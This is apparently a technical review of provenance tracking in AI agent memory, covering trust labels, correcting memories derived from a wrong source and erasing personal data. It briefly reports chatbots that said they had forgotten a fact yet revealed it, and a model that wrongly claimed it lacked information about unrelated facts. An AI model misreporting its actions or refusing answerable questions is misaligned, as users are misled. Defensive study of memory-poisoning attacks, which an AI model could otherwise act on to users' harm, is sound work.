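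In a scripted test without a language model, MemLineage stopped all three types of attack on memory, while signatures alone stopped one. The live tests were small. GPT-5.3-Codex made a forbidden call in 25% of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage, but the confidence interval for the protected agent's rate extends to 16%. On six banking cases from AgentDojo, a version of MemLineage that replaces untrusted arguments with trusted ones stopped every attack and completed five tasks, while the unprotected agent completed two. The trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers. A company would need a reliable source for them, such as its invoicing system.

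Two other designs carry trust labels into stored memory. In *PerMIT* (2026), the protected model receives untrusted data only as opaque references, much like the hidden items in Fides. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), written for an open-source agent, gives each merged memory the origins of all its parent memories and marks each origin as owner, agent, untrusted or system. Ordinary code outside the model call tracks these origins, so they aren't lost if the model omits them.

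### Label creep

Combining labels can add restrictions but never remove them. If the agent revises the supplier profile, the old profile is a parent of the new one, so the new one stays finance-only even if it no longer mentions payment terms. Security engineers call this gradual tightening label creep.

A short calculation shows how fast it happens. Suppose a fixed share of sources is finance-only and the agent draws on sources at random. All staff may read a derived item only if none of the sources behind it is restricted:

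| Sources behind the item | Open to all staff if 1% of sources are restricted | Open to all staff if 5% are restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 25 | 78% | 28% |
| 167 | 19% | 0.02% |

The last row uses the average number of source messages that Ameur and colleagues found behind each derived item when they recorded everything in the prompt. In practice, restricted documents tend to cluster in a few projects, so fewer derived items would be affected than the table shows.

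This gets worse when sources have different kinds of restriction. In the example, all staff can read the note on Alice's leave, but a careful company would limit it to human resources. Only people in both finance and human resources could then read the day summary. There may be nobody in both, in which case protecting the sources better would make the agent's memory useless to the company's staff.

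Trust labels creep in the same way. In the Fides test, the ordinary agent's completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20% once the checks applied, even though labels could build up only within a single task. An agent that reads outside emails every day and summarises its own summaries could soon have very few trusted memories left.

### What each remedy gives up

The company could keep a separate store for each audience. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes separate memory namespaces, with sharing between them only where a policy permits. A finance agent would write from all three sources and an all-staff agent only from the email and the note. This is easy to check, since no restricted text enters the open store. But the open store would contain "60 days" and nothing to contradict it, and someone would have to copy each correction across. The number of stores also grows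 quickly when there are many overlapping groups.

With smaller writing contexts, the company keeps one store, but the agent no longer summarizes the contract together with the other sources. It writes one summary from the contract and another from the email and the note. All staff can read the second summary, and the sentence about Alice no longer shares a label with the contract. The first row of the table above is close to what Ameur and colleagues measured when the model wrote from four messages at a time. However, an agent that never has the contract and the email in the same prompt can't notice that they disagree. The company could run a separate comparison and label only its result as finance-only, but this would take more calls to the model.

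Declassification means that someone with authority releases part of a restricted item to a wider audience. For example, a finance manager could approve the sentence "The supplier's payment term is 30 days" for release to all staff. This is the only one of the three remedies that gives the salesperson the right answer. The approved sentence should be a new item with its own label and a record of who approved it, because changing the label on the whole summary would release everything else in it.

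The equivalent for trust is endorsement, in which finance confirms a figure from the email so that people can act on it. Both depend on somebody reading carefully. Costa and colleagues warn that people asked to confirm too many requests stop paying attention, so a company should save reviews for facts that many people need. It could automate the narrowest releases, such as a yes or no, but repeated answers together reveal more than each one does, as with the guesses about the payment term.

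A company can also keep some sources out of memory altogether. OpenClaw's plan lets an operator exclude sessions that contain, for example, Gmail messages. This helps keep information from those sources away from people who lack access to them, but the agent also loses whatever it would have learned. The policy covers only the automatic process that builds memories, so an agent can still write to a memory file directly during an excluded session.

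### Everything seen or only what contributed

All these labels depend on which parents the software records. Recording everything in the prompt, as the sound rule requires, restricts too much. For example, a line in the supplier profile that gives Alice's job title becomes finance-only because the contract is among its recorded sources. The software could instead record only the parents that some method identifies as having contributed, but this sometimes restricts too little. The profile might state that the company must pay this supplier sooner than most others, which reveals something about the contract without sharing its wording. A method that compares texts could easily miss that link and leave the sentence open to everyone.

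The context-confinement lemma applies to access as well as deletion. Under the sound rule and the lemma's assumptions, people who can read only items outside the contract's closure learn nothing about the contract from the text of those items.

Errors in attributed labels can also build up as the agent rewrites its memories. MemLineage can have a model score how strongly each parent influenced a new item, and it passes on the untrusted label only if the score is above a threshold. Ouyang and Hou tested this with invented scores that start at 0.9 and fall by 30% at each rewriting:

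```
0.90    0.63    0.44    0.31    0.22
```

With a threshold of 0.3, the label remains through four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. By default, the software then treats the item as trusted, although an operator can reverse that. The main results for MemLineage don't test this risk, because in those runs the software gave every retrieved parent full weight.

Counting every source in a prompt can block legitimate actions. Another of their scripted tests included 13 such actions, whose prompts mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that treated the whole prompt as untrusted blocked all 13. A rule that checked the source of each argument separately allowed 9 and still blocked every value an attacker had supplied. Checking arguments separately works well for payments, where the risk lies in a few fields, such as the amount and the account number. It would help less with a summary,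 in which any sentence might contain something confidential.

Software can assign narrower labels without trusting attribution completely. Costa and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and others that first finds the parts of the prompt that influenced an answer, then has the model generate the answer again from those parts alone. The shorter list then includes everything the model saw when it wrote the final text. The choice of parts still depends on the full prompt, so it could leak a little information, but far less than relabelling the first answer could.

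For confidential material, the sound rule is the safer default, because the company can't take back what a reader has seen. A reviewer can then use attribution to find sentences to consider releasing. A wrong suggestion takes some of the reviewer's time, but it leads to a leak only if the reviewer also misses the error.

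## Correcting memories built on a wrong source

Suppose the company finds that the supplier's email caused the late payment, and the supplier sends a new version that gives 30 days. The company replaces the old email in the agent's memory. The agent still pays the next invoice on day 60, because its prompt contains the supplier profile and the extracted fact, and both still give the old term.

### How an error outlives its source

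*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cascade update problem. Summaries, saved tool results and learned procedures can all keep the error. For example, the agent may have stored a routine for scheduling this supplier's invoices on day 60. The routine doesn't mention the email, so a search for the email's wording wouldn't find it.

A correction may not last if it misses some of the derived items. If the company fixes the profile and the extracted fact but overlooks the day summary, the agent can copy "60 days" from the summary the next time it revises the profile.

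Existing memory products mostly change one record at a time. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), mem0 overwrites or deletes a record that conflicts with a new one, while Zep marks the old fact as no longer valid. Neither rechecks the facts that depended on it. In the paper's example, Zep can mark a project deadline as invalid but leave the team assignments and meetings based on it unchanged.

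*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) tests how far changes spread. In 40 of its cases, a change should invalidate other memories that are one, two or at least three steps away. The score is highest, at 100, when a system finds every affected item and flags no others:

| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |
| Zep | 67.4 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
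| Full history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| mem0 with an added cascade step | 73.4 | 62.1 | 51.0 |

The last column is rough because it covers only ten cases, but every system did worse as the distance grew.

*MEME* (2026) found that most systems stored both the rule connecting two facts and the change to one of them, but then either failed to retrieve the change or retrieved it and didn't use it in the answer. The largest improvement came from Claude Opus 4.7 with a file-based memory, because it wrote the updated values into the store as soon as a change arrived. This setup used about 70 times as many tokens as the baseline and still scored lower than models given the correct facts.

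### Withdraw everything, then repair

MemoRepair, the system that Zhao and colleagues propose, handles a correction in five steps:

1. It finds the closure of the wrong source. For the supplier's email, this includes the day summary (m1), the profile (m2) and the extracted fact (m3).
2. It withdraws the whole closure, so that no search can return any of it during the repair.
3. It plans a replacement for each derived item, using only items outside the closure, the corrected source and replacements it has already made. It can recompute the saved output of an ordinary program, but a model has to write a summary again. If the remaining material isn't enough, it removes the item.
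4. It chooses which replacements are worth making and makes them in order, parents before children.
5. It publishes a replacement only if the replacement passes validation and so did every other replacement that went into it.

Withdrawing first temporarily leaves the agent without a profile of the supplier. If an invoice falls due in that time, the agent must read the contract or ask the finance team. In a test without this step, the repair took about half as long, but all the wrong items stayed in use until it finished.

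Validation has to check more than an item's format, because a summary that gives the wrong payment term can still be well formed. Zhao and colleagues report a false-pass rate of 88.6% for format checks alone and 29.8% for tests on known tasks alone. The full set of checks passed no faulty items in their experiments, but they warn that an item can pass and still be wrong in some later context.

### Which repairs are worth their cost

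Rewriting every withdrawn item could take many calls to a model, and some items may never be needed again. MemoRepair therefore gives each possible replacement a value and a cost, and picks the set with the highest score:

```
score = total value − λ × total cost
```

The number λ sets how much weight MemoRepair gives to cost. When λ is zero, it makes every repair it can, and when λ is very high, it makes none. If a replacement needs the replacements of other withdrawn items, it can be in the set only if they are too.

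Suppose λ is 0.3. A new day summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, and a new profile has a value of 3 and a cost of 2. The agent writes the profile from the summary, so m1 is a prerequisite of m2:

```
neither:      0
m1 alone:     1 − 0.3 × 4  =  −0.2
m1 and m2:    4 − 0.3 × 6  =   2.2
```

MemoRepair repairs both the summary and the profile because the profile is valuable enough to justify repairing both, although the summary wouldn't be worth rewriting on its own. If the summary's repair cost were 12, the pair would score 4 − 0.3 × 14 = −0.2, and MemoRepair would repair neither. The company would then lose the profile, the more useful item, because of the summary's repair cost. A designer could avoid this by having the agent write the profile directly from the sources. The extracted fact needs only the corrected email, so MemoRepair can decide on it separately.

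Trying every combination would take too long with hundreds of items, so Zhao and colleagues convert the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. The problem can be pictured as a network of pipes from a start to an end. An item with a positive score of its own gets a pipe from the start, with that score as its capacity, and an item with a negative score gets a pipe to the end. A pipe that cannot be cut leads from each item to its prerequisite.

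In the first case, water flows from the start to m2 through a pipe with a capacity of 2.4, then to m1, and then to the end through a pipe with a capacity of 0.2. Cutting the 0.2 pipe stops the flow while removing the least capacity. Both items stay connected to the start, which marks them for repair. When the summary costs 12, the pipe from m1 to the end has a capacity of 2.6, so the 2.4 pipe is cut instead, and neither item stays connected to the start.

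The hard part in practice is choosing the numbers. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) adapted the method for an independent test. Chu found no published code for the method and noted that the original paper treats values and costs as given. Chu based an item's value on how many other items depended on it, and its cost on the length of the prompt needed to rewrite it. With λ at 0.3, the adapted method chose the same repairs as a simple rule that repairs everything affected. The closures in that test were small chains, so there were few repairs to choose from.

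### Actions that have already happened

The payment (a1) is in the email's closure but outside the store, so withdrawing memories doesn't change it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory protocol that treats each type of derived item differently. After a retraction, it revokes beliefs and sets summaries and profiles aside for rebuilding. For each tool action, it logs either a compensating action or an irreversible effect.

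The log entry doesn't carry out the compensation, so somebody at the company still has to pay the late fee or ask the supplier to waive it. MemTX also labels each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, which doesn't fit a bank transfer that the company can cancel only until it settles. Actions the agent has scheduled but not yet taken matter more, since the company can still change them. The company can use the lineage graph to find another invoice set for payment on day 60, provided the graph includes scheduled payments.

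Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, repair a failed run along with the memory behind it. Their software deletes the memories that somebody has identified as faulty, keeps derived items that have other trusted support, and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the final answer. They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 artificial cases in shopping, travel and customer support. To see whether a repair lasted, they repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory:

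| Method | Correct answer after repair | Failed again when repeated | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun only the affected steps that matter | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |

The third column counts only the cases that each method had repaired. The targeted repair used few resources and gave the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of those answers didn't last. Outdated memories were the main problem, and 78.1% of their repairs failed when repeated.

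The test for other support is also lenient, since one trusted source is enough to keep an item. The day summary still gives the wrong term, but it would stay in use because it also draws on the contract. In the 150 cases, 141 of 143 derived memories passed this test, and the software withdrew none of the 143. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories. A stricter rule would check the support for each claim in the summary separately.

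### How much MemoRepair restored

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records from ToolBench, in which agents call outside services, and MemoryArena, in which agents remember preferences and past events during long tasks. They deleted sources, corrected them or changed the tools that stored procedures relied on. Six existing memory systems, including mem0 and Zep, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available for use, and 92.4% to 99.7% of later actions still used invalid information.

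TierMem, one of the six, keeps the original conversation beneath its summaries, but it still left about 89% of affected items in use after a correction. Readers can follow its links to check a summary against the source, but TierMem does not withdraw the summary when the source changes.

MemoRepair left none in service. This follows from the assumption that the provenance record is complete. If the record lists every affected item and the software withdraws everything on the list, no affected item can remain. Deleting the whole closure without repairing anything gives the same zero. The experiments therefore test mainly how much MemoRepair can restore, and at what cost:

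| After a correction | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Restored by attempting every repair | 48.8% | 35.6% |
| Restored by MemoRepair | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| MemoRepair's repair cost, if attempting every repair costs 1 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Across all three kinds of change, MemoRepair restored 91% to 94% as many items as the exhaustive method, at 0.57 to 0.76 of its cost. The exact selection also helped. A simpler rule that picked items by value-to-cost ratio restored 41.2% after corrections on ToolBench, at a cost of 0.62.

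But MemoRepair never restored most of the withdrawn items. After deletions, it restored only 22.4% on ToolBench and 5.1% on MemoryArena. These percentages exclude items it had marked for removal from the start, so the restored share of all withdrawn items is even lower.

It's unclear how much the agents would have needed the rest. Zhao and colleagues calculate their task score from how many of the items a task used were missing or outdated, not from whether an agent finished the task.

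### When links are missing

Zhao and colleagues also tested an incomplete record by deleting links at random:

| Links missing | Affected items left in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A missing link does so much damage because it can hide everything further down the chain. The losses grow about as fast as if each affected item depended on a single chain of 19 links, which would be broken 17% of the time with 1% of links missing.

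Links that the model itself declares are probably much less complete than this. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) checked 400 memories that models had written from long conversations against the passages each memory cited. When the cited passages didn't fully support a memory, a wider search of the earlier conversation found the missing support in about 60% of cases. If someone corrected one of those uncited passages, software that followed the citations wouldn't find the memory. A passage can support a memory without having influenced it, so the 60% isn't a direct measure of missing links.

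The sound rule requires logging everything the model was shown, which makes the links more reliable. Each memory then has many recorded parents and usually several paths back to a source, so one missing link matters less. But correcting a single wrong source then withdraws far more memories, including many that never repeated the error.

Neither approach helps with a step that nobody logged. If a colleague copies "60 days" from the profile into a spreadsheet and the agent later reads the spreadsheet, the correction reaches the profile but not the spreadsheet. Nguyen and colleagues write that provenance links can support a later correction "without guaranteeing it".

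### Adding a correction and leaving the rest

The simplest alternative is to add the corrected email to the store and rely on the search and the model to use it over the old one. This keeps the full history and needs no lineage graph. But the old email, the summary, the profile and the extracted fact would still give 60 days, while two items would give 30.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this approach on five memory systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. They stored an outdated policy and its replacement, such as an old rule that one reviewer may approve a software release and a newer rule that forbids it. Then they asked an ordinary question and let one of nine models act on the search results. None of the systems enforced the change in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy had ended, and one recorded this but didn't pass it on to the application.

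Two systems, Graphiti (the software behind Zep) and mem0 with its usual filter switched off, returned both the old and new policies. In every scenario, they ranked the old policy above the new one, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The search ranked records by similarity to the question, and the model received only their text, without dates or status, so it couldn't tell which policy was in force.

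Shen and colleagues built a filter that withholds outdated records before the model sees them. It works if the store shows which records are outdated, or if the returned texts openly conflict. In the supplier example, it could withhold the old email, but nobody would have marked the summary or the profile as outdated. It might withhold those too if the same search returned the corrected email, but not if the search returned only the profile.

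*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies agents that can check only a limited number of memories against an archive. Corrections appear in the archive beneath the original source, and an agent learns of one only by checking the affected memory. If an agent wrote "60 days" from an email that was later corrected, the provenance link to that email is still accurate, so an accurate link doesn't show that the memory is current.

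Extra safeguards on new records can block corrections. Chen and colleagues experimented with stores that never delete anything, admitting only new records that were consistent with the existing ones. This favored false records because they were already in the majority.

### Rebuilding the store or reading the sources again

A company that keeps its original sources can delete everything derived from them and generate it again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes such a system, which keeps a permanent log of events as its main record and computes every memory from it. The company must still mark the first email as wrong in the log, or the agent will extract "60 days" again. The model may also word unaffected memories differently the second time and introduce new mistakes.

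*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends keeping the original record separate from everything derived from it, but warns that the record may hold passwords, personal data and conclusions that later proved false. Ameur and colleagues' software rebuilds less, because after a removal the model summarises only the sessions that lost memories, using the sources and memories that remain.

Chu compared several of these options using the records of 13 intensive-care patients. In each record, Chu doubled the strength of one drug, then asked two small, older models for the patient's medication list:

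| After the change | New strength listed (Qwen / Mistral) | Old strength listed | New strength listed and no other drug lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave derived items as they are | 0 / 0 | 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Withdraw affected items only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Repair affected items | 9 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 7 |
| Rebuild all memories | 8 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 8 |
| Keep no memory and read the records again | 13 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 10 |

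Withdrawing the affected items removed the old strength, but only a repair or a rebuild added the new one. The two did about equally well. Each time they missed the new strength, the correction had reached the memory and the prompt, but the model left it out of its answer. Reading the records again always gave the new strength, but it lost other drugs more often. The differences in the last column between reading again and the two kinds of repair could easily be due to chance.

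In a related test, Chu withdrew a misfiled document and counted the tokens used. Repairing the memory took a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as rebuilding it, but most of the tokens in the whole process went to writing the memory initially and reading it at each use. With one of the models, the whole process took about 7,400 tokens per patient with repair, 9,700 with a rebuild and 1,800 with no memory. The records were so short that the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the documents.

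When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Some of this saving came from extractions that hit a length limit and left content out. Reading only the relevant documents was cheapest at every length. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark on facts that an agent must work out from several records, likewise found that current memory systems did worse than a plain search of the original records.

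Chu added only material that was irrelevant to the question, which favours reading selectively. An agent that needs facts from hundreds of relevant documents would benefit more from memory. But the agent needs only one clause of one contract to set a payment date, and reading the current text before each payment would probably take less work than keeping a profile correct.

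## Deleting a source and what was written from it

Alice learns that the company's agent holds a note about her medical leave (s3), and she asks the company to erase it. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for instance if the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The article also lets the company keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so the dispute over the late fee could affect whether it must erase the note.

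The right covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. It therefore covers a sentence about Alice's leave in the day summary (m1), even though the agent wrote it, but not the supplier's payment term in the same summary.

Erasure also has to reach more copies than correction does. Leaving the old version of a corrected memory in a backup does little harm if the agent never reads that backup. But erasure fails if a copy of the memory remains there, because an intruder who steals the backup can read it.

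### Where the note survives

If the company deletes only the note, its content may remain in several places:

| Place | Why the content may still be there |
|---|---|
| Day summary (m1) | The agent wrote a sentence about Alice's leave. |
| Supplier profile (m2) | The agent may have copied that sentence from the summary. |
| Embeddings | Software can reconstruct much of a text from its embedding, and some indexes only mark a vector as deleted. |
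| Free database pages | The database marks the space as free but leaves the old bytes until new data overwrites them. |
| History tables | Some memory software saves the old text of each memory that it deletes. |
| Backups | Last night's copy is older than Alice's request. |

Ameur and colleagues measured some of this residue. They planted secrets in long conversations, such as a door code with the name of the building manager, and had a small model write memories from them. After they deleted the 35 messages that held the secrets, all 35 secrets were still in the free pages of the database. For 26 of them, the vectors alone were enough to pick the true sentence out of 100 that differed only in the numbers and names.

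They also ran mem0 with its default storage on six messages containing three secrets. They searched the memory for each topic and deleted every match, as an ordinary operator would. Afterwards, no memory in use mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files.

### Asking the agent to forget

Many users would simply tell the agent to forget something. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of this from commercial chatbots. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not keep it, but the fact came up again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, the user could delete individual prompts, but later replies still revealed the information. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often this happens.

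In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically tested whether agents forget information on request, using a benchmark called BEMULA. It has 50 invented dialogues in which users make a total of 135 requests to forget, for example, a single fact, everything about their health, or everything from a certain period. Each dialogue has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the control version, so a system that never stored the fact gets no credit.

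The researchers tested six memory systems, and also models that had the whole history in their prompt. These are some of the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model:

| System | Recalled the facts without a request | Forgot them on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted attempts to extract them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |
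| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |

LangMem forgot the most, but it also lost most of the unrelated facts. A request passed as a whole only if the system answered every question about it correctly, including the attempts at extraction, and kept the unrelated facts. The best result across all the models was 2 of the 135 requests. Because that standard is very strict, the separate scores are more useful for seeing how the systems fail.

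In most of the systems, a request to forget something doesn't delete anything from the store. A plain search system saves "please forget my address" as one more message. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them afterwards. When users replaced a fact with a new one, the systems running on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but they usually revealed the old value in response to questions designed to extract it. A model with the whole history in its prompt can only follow the instruction not to mention something, and it may apply that instruction too broadly. In 66 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 81 failures on questions about unrelated facts, it answered that it didn't have the information.

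The dialogues are synthetic, and a model graded the answers, though it agreed with people on 98 of 100 checked items. Unlike BEMULA's users, the company's administrator can delete items from the store directly, without relying on the agent to understand a request, but still has to decide which items to delete.

### Three rules for what to delete

The table shows what three possible rules would do with the note on Alice's leave:

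| Rule | Removed | Left in the agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the named item | s3 | s1, s2, m1, m2, m3 |
| Also delete a derived item if no remaining source supports it | s3 | s1, s2, m1, m2, m3 |
| Delete the whole closure | s3, m1, m2 | s1, s2, m3 |

The payment (a1) is also in the closure. The company can't delete the payment itself, but it can delete any mention of Alice from its record of the payment.

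Zep uses the second rule in Graphiti, its open-source software. It gives the example of a patient's penicillin allergy, which the agent learned from a health record, a lab report and a chat. If somebody deletes the chat, the record of the allergy stays because two sources still support it. The record that the patient prefers contact by chat disappears, because the chat was its only source. Zep says an implementation of the right to be forgotten needs to behave this way.

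The rule is reasonable in the allergy example, since deleting one message shouldn't make a hospital lose its own lab's finding. In the supplier example, it removes no more than the first rule does. The contract and the email still support the day summary, so the summary stays, including its sentence about Alice. The rule would help only if the agent had also stored a separate fact that came from the note alone.

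Recording shorter facts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent stores "Alice is away until May on medical leave" as one fact, and Alice's automatic reply later confirms that she is away until May. After the company deletes the note, the reply still supports most of the sentence, so the software may keep all of it, including the word "medical", which only the note contained. Under the second rule, the software checks whether the remaining sources justify an item, but erasure depends on whether the deleted source influenced the item's wording.

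Zep acknowledges that deleting a source doesn't rewrite the summaries of people or things that other sources still mention. It also acknowledges that if the deleted source had caused the software to mark a fact as no longer valid, the fact stays marked.

Deleting the whole closure removes the summary and the profile, whatever their wording. If the record of parents is complete and no other source repeats the note's information, the context-confinement lemma implies that the remaining text contains no information from the note. But the company also loses the summary's information about the contract and the email, which had nothing to do with Alice.

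### Closure deletion in two systems

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, applies the third rule to a chatbot with a long history and counts everything in the prompt as a parent of the reply. This matters even if the prompt includes only recent messages. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a model that is given five messages at a time still reveals that the user lives in Paris after the message that stated it is no longer in the prompt, because an intermediate reply had passed the information on.

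The rule makes deletion hard in ordinary chatbots. If each prompt includes the previous exchange, every reply depends on everything before it, so deleting one message requires deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM instead treats each question as a new session and gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the question. It logs which messages it used, and when somebody asks to delete one, it uses the log to find what else to delete.

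Ohrimenko reports a high deletion rate without a loss of usefulness in tests with two small OpenAI models. In one of the test sets, each invented user made only ten statements about themselves, so the tests are weak evidence of how the software would perform over years of use. Unless the user identifies the first message exactly, the software searches for text that resembles the request. If the search misses that message, the software also misses everything derived from it. DeLLM's definition of deletion allows the software to mark text as unavailable without erasing it from the disk.

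OpenClaw, the open-source agent, now has a similar function. The project accepted the plan for it on 25 August 2026, and its release notes, *v2026.8.1* (2026), list the finished command, "openclaw memory forget". The operator selects sessions individually, by participant or by source, and can preview the result.

According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the command deletes a tracked memory entirely if any of its origins is in a selected session. It never uses a model to remove one person's contribution from a merged text. It also deletes matching index entries, exact quotations and some internal backups, and clears the agent's whole cache of embeddings. It records the session as forgotten so the next indexing run doesn't restore the content.

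The origins are less complete than under the sound rule, because the code that combines them relies on the model to report which entries it merged. If the model takes a detail from another entry in its prompt without reporting a merger, the new entry probably lacks that origin.

According to OpenClaw, the command does not delete the original transcripts, untracked older notes, paraphrases, external backups or the memories of other agents. An empty preview means that the software found nothing more to delete, but some material may remain. OpenClaw also distinguishes recording a session as forgotten from physically or cryptographically erasing the storage.

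### Making every descendant unreadable

DeLLM and OpenClaw have to find each item that they delete. Linera, the encrypted store that Ameur and colleagues built, doesn't need to. It encrypts every item with its own key and computes the key of a derived item from the keys of its parents. In the supplier example, the keys would be:

```
key(s3) = F(s3)
key(m1) = H( key(s1), key(s2), key(s3), F(m1) )
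key(m2) = H( key(m1), F(m2) )
key(m3) = H( key(s2), F(m3) )
```

F computes a secret number for each item from a master secret, and H is a one-way function that mixes its inputs. If the company can no longer compute F(s3), it can't compute the note's key. The summary's key depends on the note's key, and the profile's key depends on the summary's, so all three items become unreadable at once in every copy, including forgotten ones. The extracted fact "60 days" stays readable because its key depends only on the email.

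The difficulty is to lose F for one item and keep it for all the others. Linera does this with a tree of secret seeds, in which each seed produces two more through a one-way function. Suppose there were only four items, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the note were number 10:

```
kept at first:          the root
computed from the root: 0 and 1
computed from 0:        00 and 01
computed from 1:        10 (the note) and 11
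kept after deletion:    0 and 11
```

After the deletion, the software can still compute 00 and 01 from seed 0, and it has 11. It has thrown away the root and seed 1, and nobody can recover them by running the function backward. The real system uses 32-bit numbers, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds to store. In a store of a million items, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds.

Each derived item also has its own secret number, so the company can erase only the profile and keep the summary. Linera protects the embeddings similarly. It encrypts them in small groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. After a deletion, it re-encrypts the remaining members as a new group, and the old group becomes unreadable.

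Ameur and colleagues prove that an attacker who later gets every file ever written, together with the current master secret, learns nothing about the content of the deleted items. The proof assumes that the attacker never saw the master secret from before the deletion. If a backup from that time includes both the secret and the encrypted files, anyone with the backup can read everything in them. The company therefore has to keep the secret out of ordinary backups, for instance by storing it in a hardware security module. Ameur and colleagues write that an operator can show that no key to the deleted data exists anywhere. That seems too strong, because an outsider can't check whether somebody at the company copied a key beforehand.

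### Seventy-one planted secrets

The main test used ten long conversations with 5,953 messages, 71 of which contained a planted secret. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the memories, either from whole sessions together with earlier memories or from four messages at a time. The researchers deleted the 71 messages and then acted as an attacker who had every file and the current keys. They counted a secret as leaked if they could find its exact text, identify it from the vectors, or read a derived memory that mentioned its topic.

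| Method of deletion | Leaked, memories from whole sessions | Leaked, memories from four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 | 69 |
| Linera with the attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 | 0 |

A separate key for each item removes the leftovers on the disk, so the 67 leaks come from what the model wrote. The model had copied 60 of the secrets word for word into derived memories. The 13 leaks under the attributed rule are milder because they revealed only the topic, for example that the user had mentioned a door code, although for Alice's leave the topic is the sensitive part.

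The zero in the last row mostly confirms the proof and shows that the software recorded the prompts correctly. The other rows are more informative about how often models copy what they read. A different model family gave the same pattern on a smaller set. Larger commercial models may copy more or less often, which would change the number of leaks under ordinary deletion but not under the sound rule.

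### How much one deletion takes with it

The sound rule erases even memories whose only link to the deleted message is that it appears somewhere in their provenance. In a run with a smaller model, erasing 35 secrets this way removed 526 items, compared with 56 under the attributed rule.

The arithmetic behind label creep also predicts this loss. If users delete a random share p of all messages, a memory written from f messages survives only if all f do, so the expected share of memories lost is:

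```
share lost = 1 − (1 − p)^f

p = 1%,  f = 3.8:   1 − 0.99^3.8  =  3.7%
p = 1%,  f = 100:   1 − 0.99^100  = 63.4%
```

The count f includes messages that reached the memory through older summaries, so it grows as an agent summarises its own summaries. With the 7-billion-parameter model, memories from whole sessions drew on an average of 181.5 messages, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories. Putting 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because many memories have far fewer sources than the average. When Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each memory's own count, it predicted 77.2%. For memories from four messages, the measured loss was 3.8%.

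Deletions in a company wouldn't be random. If Alice asks for everything about her to be deleted, most of the messages will come from a few conversations, and fewer memories will depend on them than on the same number of scattered messages. But a single request can remove many memories if the software puts recent messages in every prompt. By default, mem0 includes the last ten. When Ameur and colleagues connected it to Linera and deleted two of six messages, only 1 of 11 memories survived.

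### Rewriting, and writing from less

After the deletion, the company can have the agent write a new day summary from the contract and the email, and then a new profile from that summary. The company must not give the agent the old summary with an instruction to leave Alice out, because the old text would then be in the prompt and the new summary would belong to the closure that the company is trying to erase.

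Ameur and colleagues measured how well this restores an agent's answers. They scored the overlap in words between each answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100, and counted only questions that the surviving messages could still answer:

| Messages deleted | Whole sessions | Whole sessions, rewritten | Four messages | Four messages, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | – | 31.8 | – |
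| 1% | 13.8 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

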